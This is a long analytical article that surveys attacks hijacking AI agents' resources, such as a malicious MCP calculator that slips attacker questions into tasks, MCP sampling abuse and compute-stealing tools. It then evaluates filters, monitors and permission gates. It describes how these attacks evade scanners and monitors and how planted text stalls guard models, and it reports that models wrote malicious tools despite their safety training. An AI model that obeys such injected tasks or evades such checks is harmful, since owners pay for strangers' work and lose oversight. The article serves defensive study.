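In the first stage of the attack, the attacker publishes a calculator with a dormant extra function in a public directory of MCP tools and waits for people to install it. Suppose an agent's owner has installed it, and a user asks the agent to add up a month's travel expenses.

The second stage begins when a condition the attacker chose in advance is met. The calculator adds up the expenses but holds back the total. Instead, it fetches a task from the attacker's server, perhaps an exam question, and returns that to the agent. The agent treats the question as part of its job and works out an answer. It then usually calls the calculator again to continue with the expenses and includes its answer in the call. The calculator sends the answer to the attacker and returns the total, so the user gets the right figure a few seconds late.

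The agent stays within its permissions throughout. It doesn't open a private file or reveal a key, and it makes both calls to an approved tool on behalf of a legitimate user. Per-call authorization would probably allow both. The attacker takes the reasoning the model does between the calls, which isn't itself a tool call.

### How well it worked

Zhang and colleagues tested four models, all now more than a year old, in the OpenManus harness. They also ran DeepSeek in two other harnesses, Pydantic-AI and OWL, and in a cloud-hosted version of OpenManus. The users' tasks came from GPQA and from GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions that take web searches and several steps to answer. The attacker's tasks were questions from MMLU, a set of exams in 57 subjects. The table gives the results for GAIA tasks in the local version of OpenManus.

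| Model | Attacker's questions answered correctly | Model's published MMLU score | Tokens per task, honest tool | Tokens per task, malicious tool | Tokens per extra question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 67.9% | 87.1% | 113,906 | 123,627 | 8,888 |
| Qwen3-30B | 65.0% | 81.4% | 50,280 | 45,335 | 5,149 |
| GPT-4o | 75.6% | 88.7% | 45,420 | 56,308 | 5,919 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 43.6% | 83.4% | 78,106 | 71,965 | 5,994 |

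The average success rate of 77.25% in the paper's abstract is for DeepSeek alone, though it appears right after a mention of four model families. It averages six results, for GAIA and GPQA in each of Pydantic-AI and the two versions of OpenManus. The four models in the table average 63%. The paper gives no success rate for OWL.

These rates measure correct answers, so even a model that worked on every question the attacker sent would probably not score much above its published result. The rates also understate how often the agent uses the owner's tokens on the attacker's questions, because a wrong answer uses tokens but counts as a failure. Gemini answered only about half as many questions correctly as it normally would, which makes it less useful to the attacker, but it may still have used many of the owner's tokens.

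On average, one extra question used 18.62% as many tokens as an ordinary request. Much of this was the session's history, which the model had to reread, and only a small part was the answer. The attacker therefore gains much less than the owner loses, since he could have asked a model the same question directly, without the history. At Claude Sonnet 4.6's input rate, 6,000 tokens cost just under 2 cents, which an owner is unlikely to notice.

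The attack is also hard to detect from session totals. Qwen3-30B and Gemini used fewer tokens with the malicious tool than with the honest one, because the interruption led them to take a different and sometimes shorter route through the user's task. Zhang and colleagues also ran each task five times without the attack and found that the tokens used by one extra question fell within the normal spread between runs. With browser tools, up to eight extra questions would have stayed within that spread. The average delay was about three seconds, or 3.33%.

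The effect on the user's own task is less clear than the researchers suggest. They call it negligible and name Gemini as the worst case, with a loss of 8%, but in their published results Gemini did better under attack in six of seven comparisons. In OpenManus, the other models did better in some comparisons and worse in others. The percentages suggest that many of the comparisons used only a few dozen questions, so mixed results wouldn't be surprising. In Pydantic-AI, however, DeepSeek's accuracy fell in six of seven comparisons, by 7 to 25 percentage points. An owner might notice that the agent had become less reliable but probably wouldn't suspect the calculator.

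### A more direct route through MCP

The calculator can't collect the answer until the agent calls it again. An MCP feature called sampling removes the need for another call. It lets a tool's server send a prompt to the user's model and receive the reply, so a tool can, for example, summarize a document without its own model.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a code summarizer that used this feature in a coding assistant. The tool added a hidden request for a fictional story to its prompt, and the user's model wrote about 1,000 extra words at the user's expense. The story went back to the tool's server. The user saw only the code summary, because this assistant condensed the tool's output before displaying it.

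Unit 42 demonstrated this in one unnamed assistant and notes that others might show the full text or a warning. MCP also expects the software on the user's side to review each sampling request before passing it to the model. This provides a better opportunity for a check than the LeechHijack route does, because the request for the model's time is explicit.

### When the tool takes the processor itself

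Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalTool*, studied tools whose own code does the damage. They had coding models write 100 tools for each of 13 kinds of malicious behaviour, and ran every tool to confirm that it worked. With commercial models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, a working tool cost 1 to 4 cents on average, and the models' safety training did not stop them from writing the tools.

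Two of the 13 kinds take over computing power. When the agent calls one of these tools, the code runs on the owner's machine and keeps the processor above 90% load, or the GPU above 50%, for more than five seconds. The attacker only needs the model to choose the tool and doesn't have to persuade it to do any extra work.

Hu and colleagues call this resource hijacking, although the samples keep the hardware busy without producing anything for anyone. A real attacker would replace that workload with something useful to them, such as cryptocurrency mining.

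They then tested six scanners. VirusTotal combines the verdicts of many antivirus programs. Bandit and Semgrep search source code for insecure or suspicious patterns. Tencent A.I.G, Cisco MCP Scanner and AntGroup MCPScan are made for agent tools and use a language model to examine a tool's code and description. The table shows the percentage of compute-hijacking samples each scanner detected, first as separate tools and then with the same code hidden in real tools from public directories. The last column shows the percentage of 1,147 harmless code repositories each scanner flagged, calculated from the researchers' figures for eleven types of repository.

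| Scanner | CPU, separate | GPU, separate | CPU, hidden | GPU, hidden | Harmless repositories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bandit | 92 | 5 | 95 | 70 | 63 |
| Semgrep | 2 | 12 | 37 | 44 | 17 |
| Tencent A.I.G | 4 | 7 | 29 | 18 | 38 |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 0 | 0 | 27 | 38 | 36 |

Bandit's 92% is the only good result for the separate tools, and it comes with a high rate of false alarms. Bandit checks for insecure coding habits in general, so it may have flagged something incidental in the samples rather than the theft of processor time. Its 5% on the GPU samples is consistent with this.

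Scanners flag the code more often when it sits inside a real tool, but much of the increase probably comes from false alarms about the tool itself. AntGroup MCPScan flagged 27% of the tools with hidden CPU code and 36% of the harmless repositories, so an owner can't use its warnings to identify this kind of abuse. Together, the six scanners caught 92% of the standalone CPU samples and 15% of the GPU samples, but they also flagged about two thirds of the harmless repositories.

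VirusTotal's zero detections need careful interpretation, because antivirus programs are best at recognizing known malicious code and these samples were new. A well-known mining program packed into a tool might be much easier to detect.

### What a scan could find

These results are poor, but a scanner can at least inspect the malicious code in the MalTool samples, because the code that loads the processor has to be in the package the owner installs. Hu and colleagues' test, which ran each tool and measured the load, detected all of the samples. However, the test was designed to look for a known behavior, and a legitimate tool may also have good reason to use a GPU.

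LeechHijack gives a scanner much less to detect. Zhang and colleagues tested two scanners, MCP-scan and MCP-watch. MCP-scan issued one warning, a false alarm about the wording of the calculator's description. MCP-watch listed the same 13 problems for the benign and malicious versions.

If the tool is installed on the owner's machine, its code still contains a connection to an outside server and a branch that swaps the tool's result for text from that server. A careful reviewer might question that connection in a calculator, but a search tool has to contact outside servers anyway. If the attacker hosts the tool, the owner can't read its code and sees only the replies. The attacker could have it work normally until many people had installed it, then start sending tasks. A tool like those in MalTool can't be hidden this way, because on the attacker's server it would only use the attacker's own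 processor.

The agent's history still contains someone else's question and the agent's work on it. A second model that read complete logs identified between 39% and 96% of the hijacked sessions, depending on the harness and the model.

### What has turned up in real registries

Both attacks require someone to install the tool, which doesn't seem to be much of an obstacle. In a user study in *Beyond the Protocol* (2025), 15 of 20 participants chose at least one malicious MCP server. After participants were warned that some of the servers were malicious, only one identified all four, and eight identified none.

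The agent also has to pick the tool from those installed. In *A2M*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tuned the names and descriptions of malicious tools until GLM-4.6 called them 93.6% of the time on average. The tools' replies then steered the agent to the attacker's goal in 74.4% of attempts. Those goals were leaks, system damage and derailed reasoning, not useful work for an outsider. The researchers tuned and tested the attack on the same model.

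Registries contain malicious packages. Most of the evidence concerns skills, particularly those on ClawHub, the main registry for OpenClaw. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) examined 66,157 skills that were on ClawHub on 20 April 2026 and confirmed 627 as malicious, just under 1%. By 15 July, only 23 were still identifiable there. An earlier survey, which *SKILLLITE* (2026) summarizes, confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 from public registries.

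Most of these skills are used for theft. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from public sources and found that 86.6% showed the same behaviour, which belonged to a campaign to steal cryptocurrency. Two accounts had published 81% of the collection. They also have a category for resource abuse, meaning cryptocurrency mining, flooding attacks and programs that copy themselves until a machine stops responding, but that category and 13 others together cover the remaining 94 or so skills.

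*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes the ClawHavoc campaign, in which twelve accounts published at least 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub. The skills installed programs that collected passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and API keys for model providers. A thief with such a key has little reason to build something as roundabout as LeechHijack. That could change if owners hide their keys from agents and their tools, because borrowing the agent would then be one of the remaining ways to get free inference.

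ClawHub also lists *ClawSwarm*, a skill that openly puts agents to work for others. Its page invites agents to register automatically, complete tasks for bounties and earn HBAR, a cryptocurrency. ClawHub flagged the skill as suspicious but still offered it for download. An owner who knowingly installs it has agreed to this use, so the agent hasn't been hijacked. But if an agent installed it without asking, the owner would be paying for strangers' tasks.

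The published evidence of tools that secretly divert a model's work appears to consist only of laboratory demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues ran every test in a sandbox with their own agents and tools, and Unit 42 built its own summarizer. But the surveys are weak evidence that no such tools exist, because they count skills, while both demonstrations used MCP tools, and because a snapshot of a registry can't show what a remotely hosted tool will later send to an agent.

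## Can intent filtering or behavioural monitoring recognise the abuse?

An owner can't vet every tool and every person who talks to the agent, but software might recognize abuse when it happens. An intent filter reads a request before the agent acts on it and has to infer the request's purpose. A behavioural monitor checks the agent's actions, reasoning or consumption for signs that something is wrong, and to do this it has to infer whom the work serves.

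### One sentence from two people

Suppose a company's head of research writes to the company's agent in the team chat, "Please fine-tune the small model on the attached examples and send me the test results." A supplier's employee then posts the same sentence with the same file. Of the two, only the head of research is allowed to use the company's GPU.

An intent filter that reads only the text can't distinguish a legitimate user from an abuser when both send the same request to fine-tune a model. It can correctly identify the purpose, but fine-tuning is one of the agent's jobs. If the filter allows 90% of such requests, it will allow 90% from either user, however capable its underlying model is.

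A behavioural monitor has more information than an intent filter, but nearly all of it follows from the request. The tool calls, the GPU hours and the agent's reasoning about what the user wants would therefore be much the same for both people.

Some outsiders reveal themselves through their wording. A filter can act on these clues, but the outsiders can leave them out of their next attempt. Employees also write hurried requests that look suspicious.

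A defence that only makes the agent more reluctant to act will block legitimate work as well as attacks. A test of whether a defence recognises abuse therefore has to compare how often it blocks each.

### Three defences on OpenClaw

Zeng and colleagues ran such a test on three existing defences. They used DeepSeek-V4-Pro on OpenClaw and changed only the defence, keeping the same cases, tools, time limits and simulated environment. The task success rate (TSR) is the share of the 900 authorized tasks that the agent completes. Completion is judged by the same kind of behavioural checks used to judge the attacks.

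The simplest defence is to add a safety policy on resource use, written in Chinese, to the instruction file that the agent receives on every turn. The agent then acts as its own intent filter, because it has to weigh the policy against the request before it acts.

*AgentDoG 1.5* (Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, 2026) presents the second defence, a family of small models that classify an agent's whole run as safe or unsafe, based on the user's messages, the tool calls and the tools' replies. Covering the whole run lets them detect harm that emerges only over several steps, each of which looks acceptable alone. For unsafe runs, they can also identify where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm could follow. The models have between 0.8 and 8 billion parameters, and the laboratory trained them on only about 1,000 examples.

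The laboratory's categories for OpenClaw even include ambiguity about the sender's identity, but a model can assign that label only if the record shows who the sender was, or at least that the sender's identity might matter.

The third defence, AlignmentCheck, is one of a set of open-source guards from Meta described in *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025). A second language model reads the agent's reasoning and actions as the agent works and compares them with the user's stated objective. If the agent starts to pursue something else, AlignmentCheck can stop it. Meta uses LlamaFirewall in production, but Chennabasappa and colleagues call AlignmentCheck experimental.

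The results, in percent, are as follows. The last column gives the gap in percentage points.

| Defence | ASR | TSR | TSR minus ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 90.4 | 6.3 |
| Written policy | 57.1 | 64.6 | 7.5 |
| AgentDoG 1.5 | 83.0 | 85.9 | 2.9 |
| AlignmentCheck | 55.1 | 65.4 | 10.3 |

The written policy and AlignmentCheck stopped about a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but more than half of all attacks still worked. Neither widened the gap by more than four points, and AgentDoG narrowed it. In the same test, ResGate, an authorization check that Zeng and colleagues propose, had an attack success rate of 23.6% and a task success rate of 89.3%.

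### A verdict after the tools have run

AgentDoG's poor result may be due more to timing than to recognition. In the online version that the laboratory describes, a proxy records the agent's run and uses AgentDoG only to decide whether to release the final reply, by which point the agent has already used its tools.

The laboratory made this choice for two reasons. A long task can involve dozens or hundreds of tool calls, and checking each one would noticeably slow the agent. Harnesses also differ in where they let developers insert a check, but the popular ones all allow one before the final reply.

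This is early enough to prevent some harms. The laboratory tested the online version on cases where blocking the reply could still prevent the harm. For example, it used AgentHazard's attacks that make an agent reveal its hidden instructions, but left out the benchmark's resource exhaustion category. The version with 4 billion parameters reduced the share of unsafe replies in those cases from 42% to 27%.

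With a GPU job, the same check would come too late to save any computing time. It could still keep the test results from the outsider, which would make the attack pointless for him, but the owner would already have paid for the run. Since the ASR counts any such use of the resource, a guard that only blocks replies could hardly lower it.

Zeng and colleagues don't say where in the loop they placed AgentDoG, so we can't tell from its ASR of 83.0% whether it failed to recognise the attacks or recognised them too late. They also report that the defences used GPT-5.5 for all judging, but AgentDoG 1.5 is itself a trained model, so it is unclear which of the two judged the runs.

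### Why the outsider's goal passes an alignment check

AlignmentCheck is designed for a different threat. In an example from Chennabasappa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to plan a beach holiday. The agent reads a travel review page where an attacker has planted instructions to summarize the user's chat history and send it to another site. When the agent begins to summarize the chats, its actions no longer help plan the holiday, and AlignmentCheck stops it before it sends anything.

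This works because the user's request is a trustworthy standard for judging everything the agent does later. But if an outsider openly asks for a training run, that standard is the attacker's own goal, and an agent that starts the training is doing what the user asked. Strictly speaking, an agent that stopped to consult its owner would depart from the user's objective.

Yet AlignmentCheck reduced the attack success rate by 29 points. One likely reason is that ResourceHijackBench scenarios include a cover task, so using the resource may look like a departure from the job the prompt appears to describe. The judging model may also have flagged actions that looked risky regardless of the user's goal. The published results don't separate these explanations.

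An alignment check is better suited to abuse that starts in a tool's reply or planted text. The exam question in LeechHijack and the files from the wrong project in Li's example both depart from a trustworthy user's request. Padding is harder to catch this way, because fetching another page of search results does serve the user's goal.

A filter can work well when attacks have a recognizable form. PromptGuard 2, another part of LlamaFirewall, is a small classifier that detects explicit attempts to override a model's instructions. On a private benchmark in English, its larger version caught 97.5% of such attacks while flagging only 1% of harmless prompts. But it isn't designed to catch an outsider who politely asks for a training run, because that request contains no explicit attempt to override instructions.

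### Recognition or reluctance?

Zeng and colleagues suggest that the written policy and AlignmentCheck may work partly by restricting the agent in general. The averages support this, since the policy cut the ASR by 27 points and the TSR by 26, and AlignmentCheck cut them by 29 and 25.

A guard that blocked 30% of all requests at random would have produced an ASR of 59% and a TSR of 63%. The written policy produced 57% and 65%, and AlignmentCheck 55% and 65%. Compared with a random guard adjusted to the same TSR, AlignmentCheck's ASR is six points lower and the written policy's is three points lower, though a three-point difference could easily be due to chance.

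The results vary more by category. The table shows by how many percentage points each defence lowered the success rates of attacks and of authorized tasks.

| Category | Policy: attacks | Policy: tasks | AlignmentCheck: attacks | AlignmentCheck: tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 35 | 25 | 12 | 11 |
| Condition | 33 | 14 | 43 | 7 |
| Energy | 25 | 25 | 37 | 25 |
| Social and symbolic | 30 | 45 | 33 | 47 |
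| Knowledge | 24 | 27 | 37 | 46 |
| Interaction | 15 | 20 | 10 | 15 |

For condition resources, such as keys and permissions, AlignmentCheck did tell attacks and authorized tasks apart. It reduced successful attacks by 43 points and legitimate work by only 7, a difference far too large to be noise with about 150 cases on each side. Perhaps key misuse is familiar enough for a language model to detect, or perhaps the attack prompts in this category contain more clues. An owner might use AlignmentCheck for this category alone, but someone should first repeat the result on new prompts, because it is the best of six results and may be partly due to chance.

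Both defences blocked more of the owner's work than of the attacker's when the resources were social and symbolic, such as official accounts and maintainer identities. Under AlignmentCheck, attacks on these resources succeeded 52% of the time and the owner's tasks 35%. Under the written policy, the rates were 56% and 37%.

So the defences responded to differences in the text, but those differences weren't reliable signs of abuse. Responding to them helped with keys and hurt with reputation, and on average the two effects nearly cancelled out.

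If the benchmark's average rates carried over to a company that receives 1,000 requests a day, ten of them from outsiders, AlignmentCheck would prevent about three hijackings a day and cause about 250 legitimate tasks to fail. Most companies would soon turn it off because of the failed tasks.

Some of those failures might only be delays, because nobody answers an agent's requests for confirmation in the benchmark. In real use, the owner could answer in a few seconds, although an outsider could too.

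Zeng and colleagues also don't say whether the three existing defences had access to the trusted line that names the owner in authorized tasks. If so, the defences blocked about a quarter of the owner's work despite direct evidence that the owner had requested it. Otherwise, they had to rely on the wording alone, as the filter in the team chat does.

Small differences in these results deserve little weight, because the test used one agent model and results vary from run to run. For example, the owner's tasks on material resources succeeded four percentage points more often with AgentDoG than without it, although a guard has no obvious way to improve the agent's work.

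### When the request is outside the agent's job

Intent filtering is easier if the agent has a single, narrow job, because the filter only has to check whether a question belongs to that job, not who is asking. The openly available models that Lei and colleagues turned into single-purpose assistants were often poor at this check.

Lei and colleagues also tested six commercial models in English. The table shows the percentage of questions within its job that each model accepted. It also shows the percentage of unrelated questions that each model refused, first as originally written and then when disguised to look relevant.

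| Model | Job questions accepted | Unrelated questions refused | Disguised questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7 | 98.9 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8 | 97.6 | 92.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since replaced, did very well, and much better than any of the three defences did on OpenClaw. A strong model can therefore keep to a subject when its instructions define the subject clearly. But an operator who picks a cheaper model for a support bot may get a much weaker filter. GPT-4o mini refused most of the unrelated questions, but also more than a third of the questions it was supposed to answer.

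A high score on this test doesn't guarantee that a model will stay on topic against a determined user. Lei and colleagues consider a high score necessary but not sufficient. They report that a further rewording led ChatGPT and Claude to answer a coding question outside the assistant's job.

They also tried adding a reminder after the user's message, telling the model to return to its original instructions. With Llama-3.3 70B, refusals of disguised questions rose from 4% to 85%, while acceptance of proper questions fell by only about one percentage point. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the same reminder raised refusals from 37% to 94% but cut acceptance of proper questions from 97% to 57%. An operator therefore has to test such a reminder on both kinds of question with the model it uses, much as with the written policy on OpenClaw.

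Once a model has answered one disguised question, it can become more likely to answer others. In a test with a human-resources assistant, Lei and colleagues first gave each model a disguised question that it was likely to answer and then asked it others. Mistral 24B's refusal rate for disguised questions fell from 93% to 29%, and Llama-3.3 70B's fell from 69% to 3%. A separate filter that judged each message on its own might avoid this problem, but it would miss requests that an attacker spreads over several messages.

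Refusing unrelated requests would have blocked most of the coding help the developers wanted from Chipotle's bot. It wouldn't have stopped someone from asking the bot ten thousand questions about burritos to run up the bill. Refusal also blocks less as an agent can do more, because fewer requests fall outside its job. It doesn't help the company with the GPU, for example, because fine-tuning a model is part of its agent's job and the supplier's request is on topic.

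### Watching consumption

A monitor can also ignore the content and track how many tokens, tool calls or minutes the agent uses. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) include denial of service among fourteen categories of threat that they think operators should monitor after deployment. Their examples are oversized requests, unbounded loops, bursts of tool calls and the use of expensive tools. They argue that operators should expect such incidents and keep logs that link each type of attack to the traces it leaves. This is a position paper and does not measure how well any particular detector works.

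How well such a detector could work depends on how far abuse exceeds normal use. As a rough guide, an alarm set at 10 cents per session would have caught about three quarters of the attacks in DoW-Bench's priced sessions without flagging any of the nine harmless ones. But zero false alarms in nine sessions is compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 28%. Even a rate of 1% would mean about 100 false alarms a day for a company that runs 10,000 harmless sessions daily.

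The same 10-cent threshold would also fail on a different agent. In the Clawdrain tests, the median ordinary request to Claude on OpenClaw cost about 19 cents at full price, so at least half of the ordinary requests would have set off the alarm.

Comparing an agent's consumption with its own normal level works better for large increases, such as the fivefold increase in Clawdrain's Claude sessions. Operators would still have to distinguish attacks from unusually large jobs, since both can raise consumption by similar amounts. A developer who asks an agent to reorganize a whole code repository may use more tokens in an afternoon than in the rest of the week.

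Small diversions are much harder to find. LeechHijack's extra questions stayed within the normal variation between runs, so an alarm sensitive enough to catch them would go off constantly. Averaging over many sessions would normally help, but not with the two models that used fewer tokens under that attack.

Hijacking may not raise consumption, since the supplier's training job uses no more GPU hours than one run by the head of research. A monitor that compares each person's use with their usual behaviour might notice a supplier who has never used the GPU before. To make that comparison, the harness has to attach a verified identity to every job, including background jobs that keep running after the conversation ends.

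Even so, a consumption monitor, unlike a check on the final reply, can measure usage after every call and stop a resource-heavy session partway through, as a fixed budget would.

### The guard's own bill

A guard that is a language model also uses tokens and time. In the earlier example, an agent makes 20 model calls and reads 610,000 input tokens in total. A guard that rereads the whole history at every step will read roughly as many again. If it reads the history only once, before the final reply, it reads about 60,000 tokens.

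The guard also takes time to answer. The 4-billion-parameter version of *AgentDoG 1.5* wrote between 377 and 493 tokens per verdict on average, which takes roughly 8 to 10 seconds at the speeds the laboratory measured. Most users would accept this delay once per reply, but checking 20 tool calls would add about three minutes. The delay is therefore a reason to run the check towards the end of the task, when the agent has already used the resource.

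Attackers can deliberately make the guard's checks take longer. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Shield to Target* that text planted in material an agent reads can make the guard reason for far longer than usual. (This is a different group from the one behind *Beyond Max Tokens*.) In tests of the guard alone, across eight models, its analysis grew to between 13 and 63 times its normal length. In complete agent systems, the largest slowdown made a single check take 148 times as long as usual, or more than 12 minutes.

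The 148-fold slowdown is the worst case. In the same multi-agent system, planted text in tool replies or in messages between agents slowed the guard 8- to 10-fold on average, while text in the user's own instruction had little effect. Even an eightfold slowdown is a serious delay for a component that runs before every action.

One slow check can also hold up other agents. When several agents shared one guard in this system, a single affected agent occupied it for over 12 minutes. The others waited about two minutes, and the system completed 23% less work in a given time.

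The attack makes a guard meant to defend against resource abuse consume excess resources itself. The agent may make no unusual tool calls and use no more tokens than normal, because the guard does the extra computation. A monitor that counts only the agent's tokens would miss the attack, so the owner also needs to meter the guard.

Zhou and colleagues argue that a more capable guard could make matters worse, because it follows the planted structure more faithfully. Their results on this point are mixed. In a web shop test, the older and simpler GPT-4o mini slowed down 28-fold, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, slowed down 7-fold.

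Limiting the guard's tokens or time caps its resource use, but the owner then has to decide whether the agent may proceed when the guard reaches the limit without a verdict. Zhou and colleagues tried both options on ten shopping tasks, with a limit of 30 seconds per check. When the agent could proceed after a timeout, it completed six tasks. In one of them, a purchase, ten checks timed out, so the agent submitted the payment without a review. When a timeout blocked the action, the guard stopped 34 of 55 actions and the agent completed only three tasks, compared with five without any attack. Ten tasks are too few to compare the completion rates closely.

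The same choice arises with AgentDoG, which the laboratory limited to 1,024 tokens per verdict, or about 21 seconds at the measured speed. Zhou and colleagues conclude that an attacker wins under either policy. An owner concerned mainly about resources may be able to avoid this problem, because some actions put more resources at risk than others. After a timeout, the harness could let the agent read a public web page but hold back a payment, a training run or a post from the official account until a person approves it. The harness can make that decision without a language model, as long as the owner has listed in advance which actions need approval.

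## Can fixed rules decide who may use which resource?

The written policy, AgentDoG and AlignmentCheck all depended on judging from words or behaviour whether a job was legitimate. Policy enforcement instead relies on rules the owner writes in advance about who may do what. Ordinary code outside the model checks each request or tool call against those rules. Nobody can persuade the code to make an exception, and it gives the same answer every time.

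However, code can only apply rules to facts in a fixed form, such as a name, a category or an amount. People write to agents in sentences, so something has to turn those sentences into facts first.

### One request, two people, one gate

ResGate, the check that Zeng and colleagues propose, runs once, on the user's first request, before the agent starts work. It uses a small language model to process the request and ordinary code to apply the rules.

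Suppose the head of research and the supplier's employee each send the fine-tuning request from the earlier team chat example. Suppose also that the company's allowlist, the file of permitted uses, lets anyone check the status of any resource and lets the head of research consume computing power.

The supplier's message first goes to the small model (DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the tests), which fills in a form. It records that the request involves a valuable resource, that the resource's category is energy, which is where ResGate's instructions put GPUs, and that the purpose is to fine-tune a model. It records the operation as consuming, from a list that also includes reading a status, transferring, controlling, exfiltrating, modifying and "other". The small model doesn't decide whether the supplier may do this, and it is instructed to ignore any claim of permission in the message.

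The code then looks up the category and operation. It takes the requester's name from the harness, which records who has logged in, and not from the message. Anyone may check the status of energy resources, but this request would consume them, and the supplier isn't on the list of people with further rights, so the code blocks the request before it reaches the agent. When the head of research sends the same sentence, the form is the same, but the request goes through because her name is on the list.

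If the supplier had only asked whether the GPU was free, the code would have let his request through. The code also sends requests straight to the agent when the model marks them as involving no valuable resource. It refuses a request if the model's output is unusable or names an unknown category.

### What the 23.6% measures

ResGate has an attack success rate of 23.6% and a task success rate of 89.3%, a gap of almost 66 percentage points. The gap for AlignmentCheck, the best of the other three defences, is about 10 points. The table gives the results by category, in percent.

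| Category | Attacks, no defence | Attacks, ResGate | Owner's tasks, no defence | Owner's tasks, ResGate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 76.9 | 12.7 | 85.3 | 97.3 |
| Condition | 92.0 | 32.7 | 98.7 | 90.0 |
| Energy | 93.9 | 19.3 | 93.3 | 94.7 |
| Social and symbolic | 85.3 | 6.0 | 82.0 | 88.7 |
| Knowledge | 87.3 | 58.7 | 88.0 | 87.3 |
| Interaction | 68.9 | 12.0 | 95.3 | 78.0 |

To get the attack figures, Zeng and colleagues took the 750 attacks that had succeeded without a defence, ran the requests through ResGate, and counted every one it let through as a success. The percentages correspond to about 212 attacks, of which 88 were on knowledge resources and 49 on condition resources, together almost two thirds of the total. AlignmentCheck let fewer attacks on knowledge resources succeed (50.3%) than ResGate did, but it badly disrupted the owner's own tasks.

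The allowlist can't have caused these failures. Zeng and colleagues ran the attacks under a policy with no authorized users, which let an anonymous requester only check the status of resources. The code would therefore have refused any request labelled as consuming, transferring or modifying a resource of any category. An attack could get through only if the small model labelled it as a status check or as involving no valuable resource.

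So the remaining successful attacks come from the extraction stage, but they may not all be extraction errors. Some requests may really have asked only for a status, and the agent then did more than was asked. ResGate records a reason for each decision, but Zeng and colleagues don't report how many attacks passed for each reason.

A likely explanation for the poor result on knowledge is that none of the form's named operations covers reading a document's contents. If an outsider asks a question that the agent can answer from internal notes, "exfiltrate" sounds too strong, and the mildest alternative is the status check, which everyone is allowed to make. The instructions also treat working with text supplied by the requester as ordinary work, and the model could easily misclassify internal material as the requester's own. Similarly, some uses of an API key may have looked like checks of a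 quota or a configuration. Adding a "read contents" operation and running the 750 requests again would test this explanation with little effort.

A more serious limitation is that passing this test barely required the allowlist. All the attacks were anonymous, and all 900 authorized tasks came from a single identity, "ops-owner-01", which was allowed every action on every resource. A gate that used no language model and checked only for that name would have beaten ResGate, because it would have stopped every attack and let every authorized task through.

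Such a gate would be too strict for a chat where outsiders may ask questions, so ResGate's extraction stage is meant to let harmless questions through. The test included no harmless requests from outsiders, so it doesn't show how well ResGate does this. It also didn't include a colleague who may use the GPU but not the official account. The results are good evidence that checking a verified name is more useful than judging the wording of the request again, but much weaker evidence that ResGate can administer a realistic set of permissions.

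The results on authorized tasks also vary in ways the gate doesn't explain. With ResGate, tasks on material resources succeeded 12 points more often, although a gate can only block requests, and tasks on interaction resources succeeded 17 points less often, although the owner was entitled to use them. Zeng and colleagues don't separate refusals by the gate from failures by the agent, so the average of 89.3% may hide a real problem with messages and approvals.

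### Where one form is too simple

A company that wanted different rules for different resources would also need the small model to sort requests consistently. Zeng and colleagues define the categories differently in their benchmark and in ResGate's instructions. The benchmark counts GPUs as material resources and cloud budgets as energy resources, while the instructions put GPUs under energy and money under material. This made no difference in the test because every category had the same rule. But a company that lets its engineers use GPUs but not make payments would have to make the definitions match.

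The form allows only one category per request. If a colleague asks the agent to train a model and announce it from the company's official account, the small model can enter either the GPU or the account, and the code checks only the one entered.

The permissions are also coarse. Each category has one list of people with extra rights and one list of operations, and everyone on the first list may perform every operation on the second. For example, someone allowed to send a message to the team chat is also allowed to email every customer.

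### What the first request doesn't reveal

ResGate decides whether to approve a request before the agent has read anything else. It would approve the question from Li's researcher about a failed job and never examine the unrelated job that the agent launches after reading the poisoned log. It would also miss the exam question that the calculator in LeechHijack inserts into a legitimate user's task.

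An authorized user can also have an improper purpose. If the head of research asks for a model for her brother's business, the small model may write that purpose on the form, but ResGate's code checks only the category and operation, not the purpose or beneficiary. This omission is surprising because Zeng and colleagues' own account of what makes hijacking illegitimate includes both.

The task or the permission may also change while the agent is working. Each case in the test had one message, but a real user might start with a status check and then ask for a training run. Running ResGate on every new message would deal with that, but it wouldn't help if the head of research lost her GPU rights an hour into a long job. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) reports experiments in which agents relied on approvals that were no longer valid. When the receiving service checked only the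 version of the resource, it applied all twelve changes whose approval had been revoked to production systems. The paper proposes that the service check the authority again at the moment the change takes effect, using a single-use reservation that soon expires.

### Checking each call

Mellafe Zuvic proposes ScopeGate, which sits between the model and its tools and examines every call. No language model takes part in the decision. The operator writes the rules and keeps them where the agent can't change them.

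Suppose the agent proposes a refund of $80 to a particular account. ScopeGate first checks the scope, or whether the rules list the refund tool. It then checks authorization, or whether the account is on an approved list. The third stage is a money ceiling, which requires the amount to be an ordinary number between zero and, say, $100. The fourth requires an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a payment system detect a repeated request and avoid paying twice. The last stage is default deny, so ScopeGate refuses any call that hasn't passed all the others, including one that causes an error.

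ScopeGate blocked the payout call that LangChain had carried out in Mellafe Zuvic's mock shop. The block came at the second stage, because the attacker's account wasn't on the list. The result would be the same whether the model proposed the call because of planted text, a fault of its own or a persuasive stranger, since the account number would be the same.

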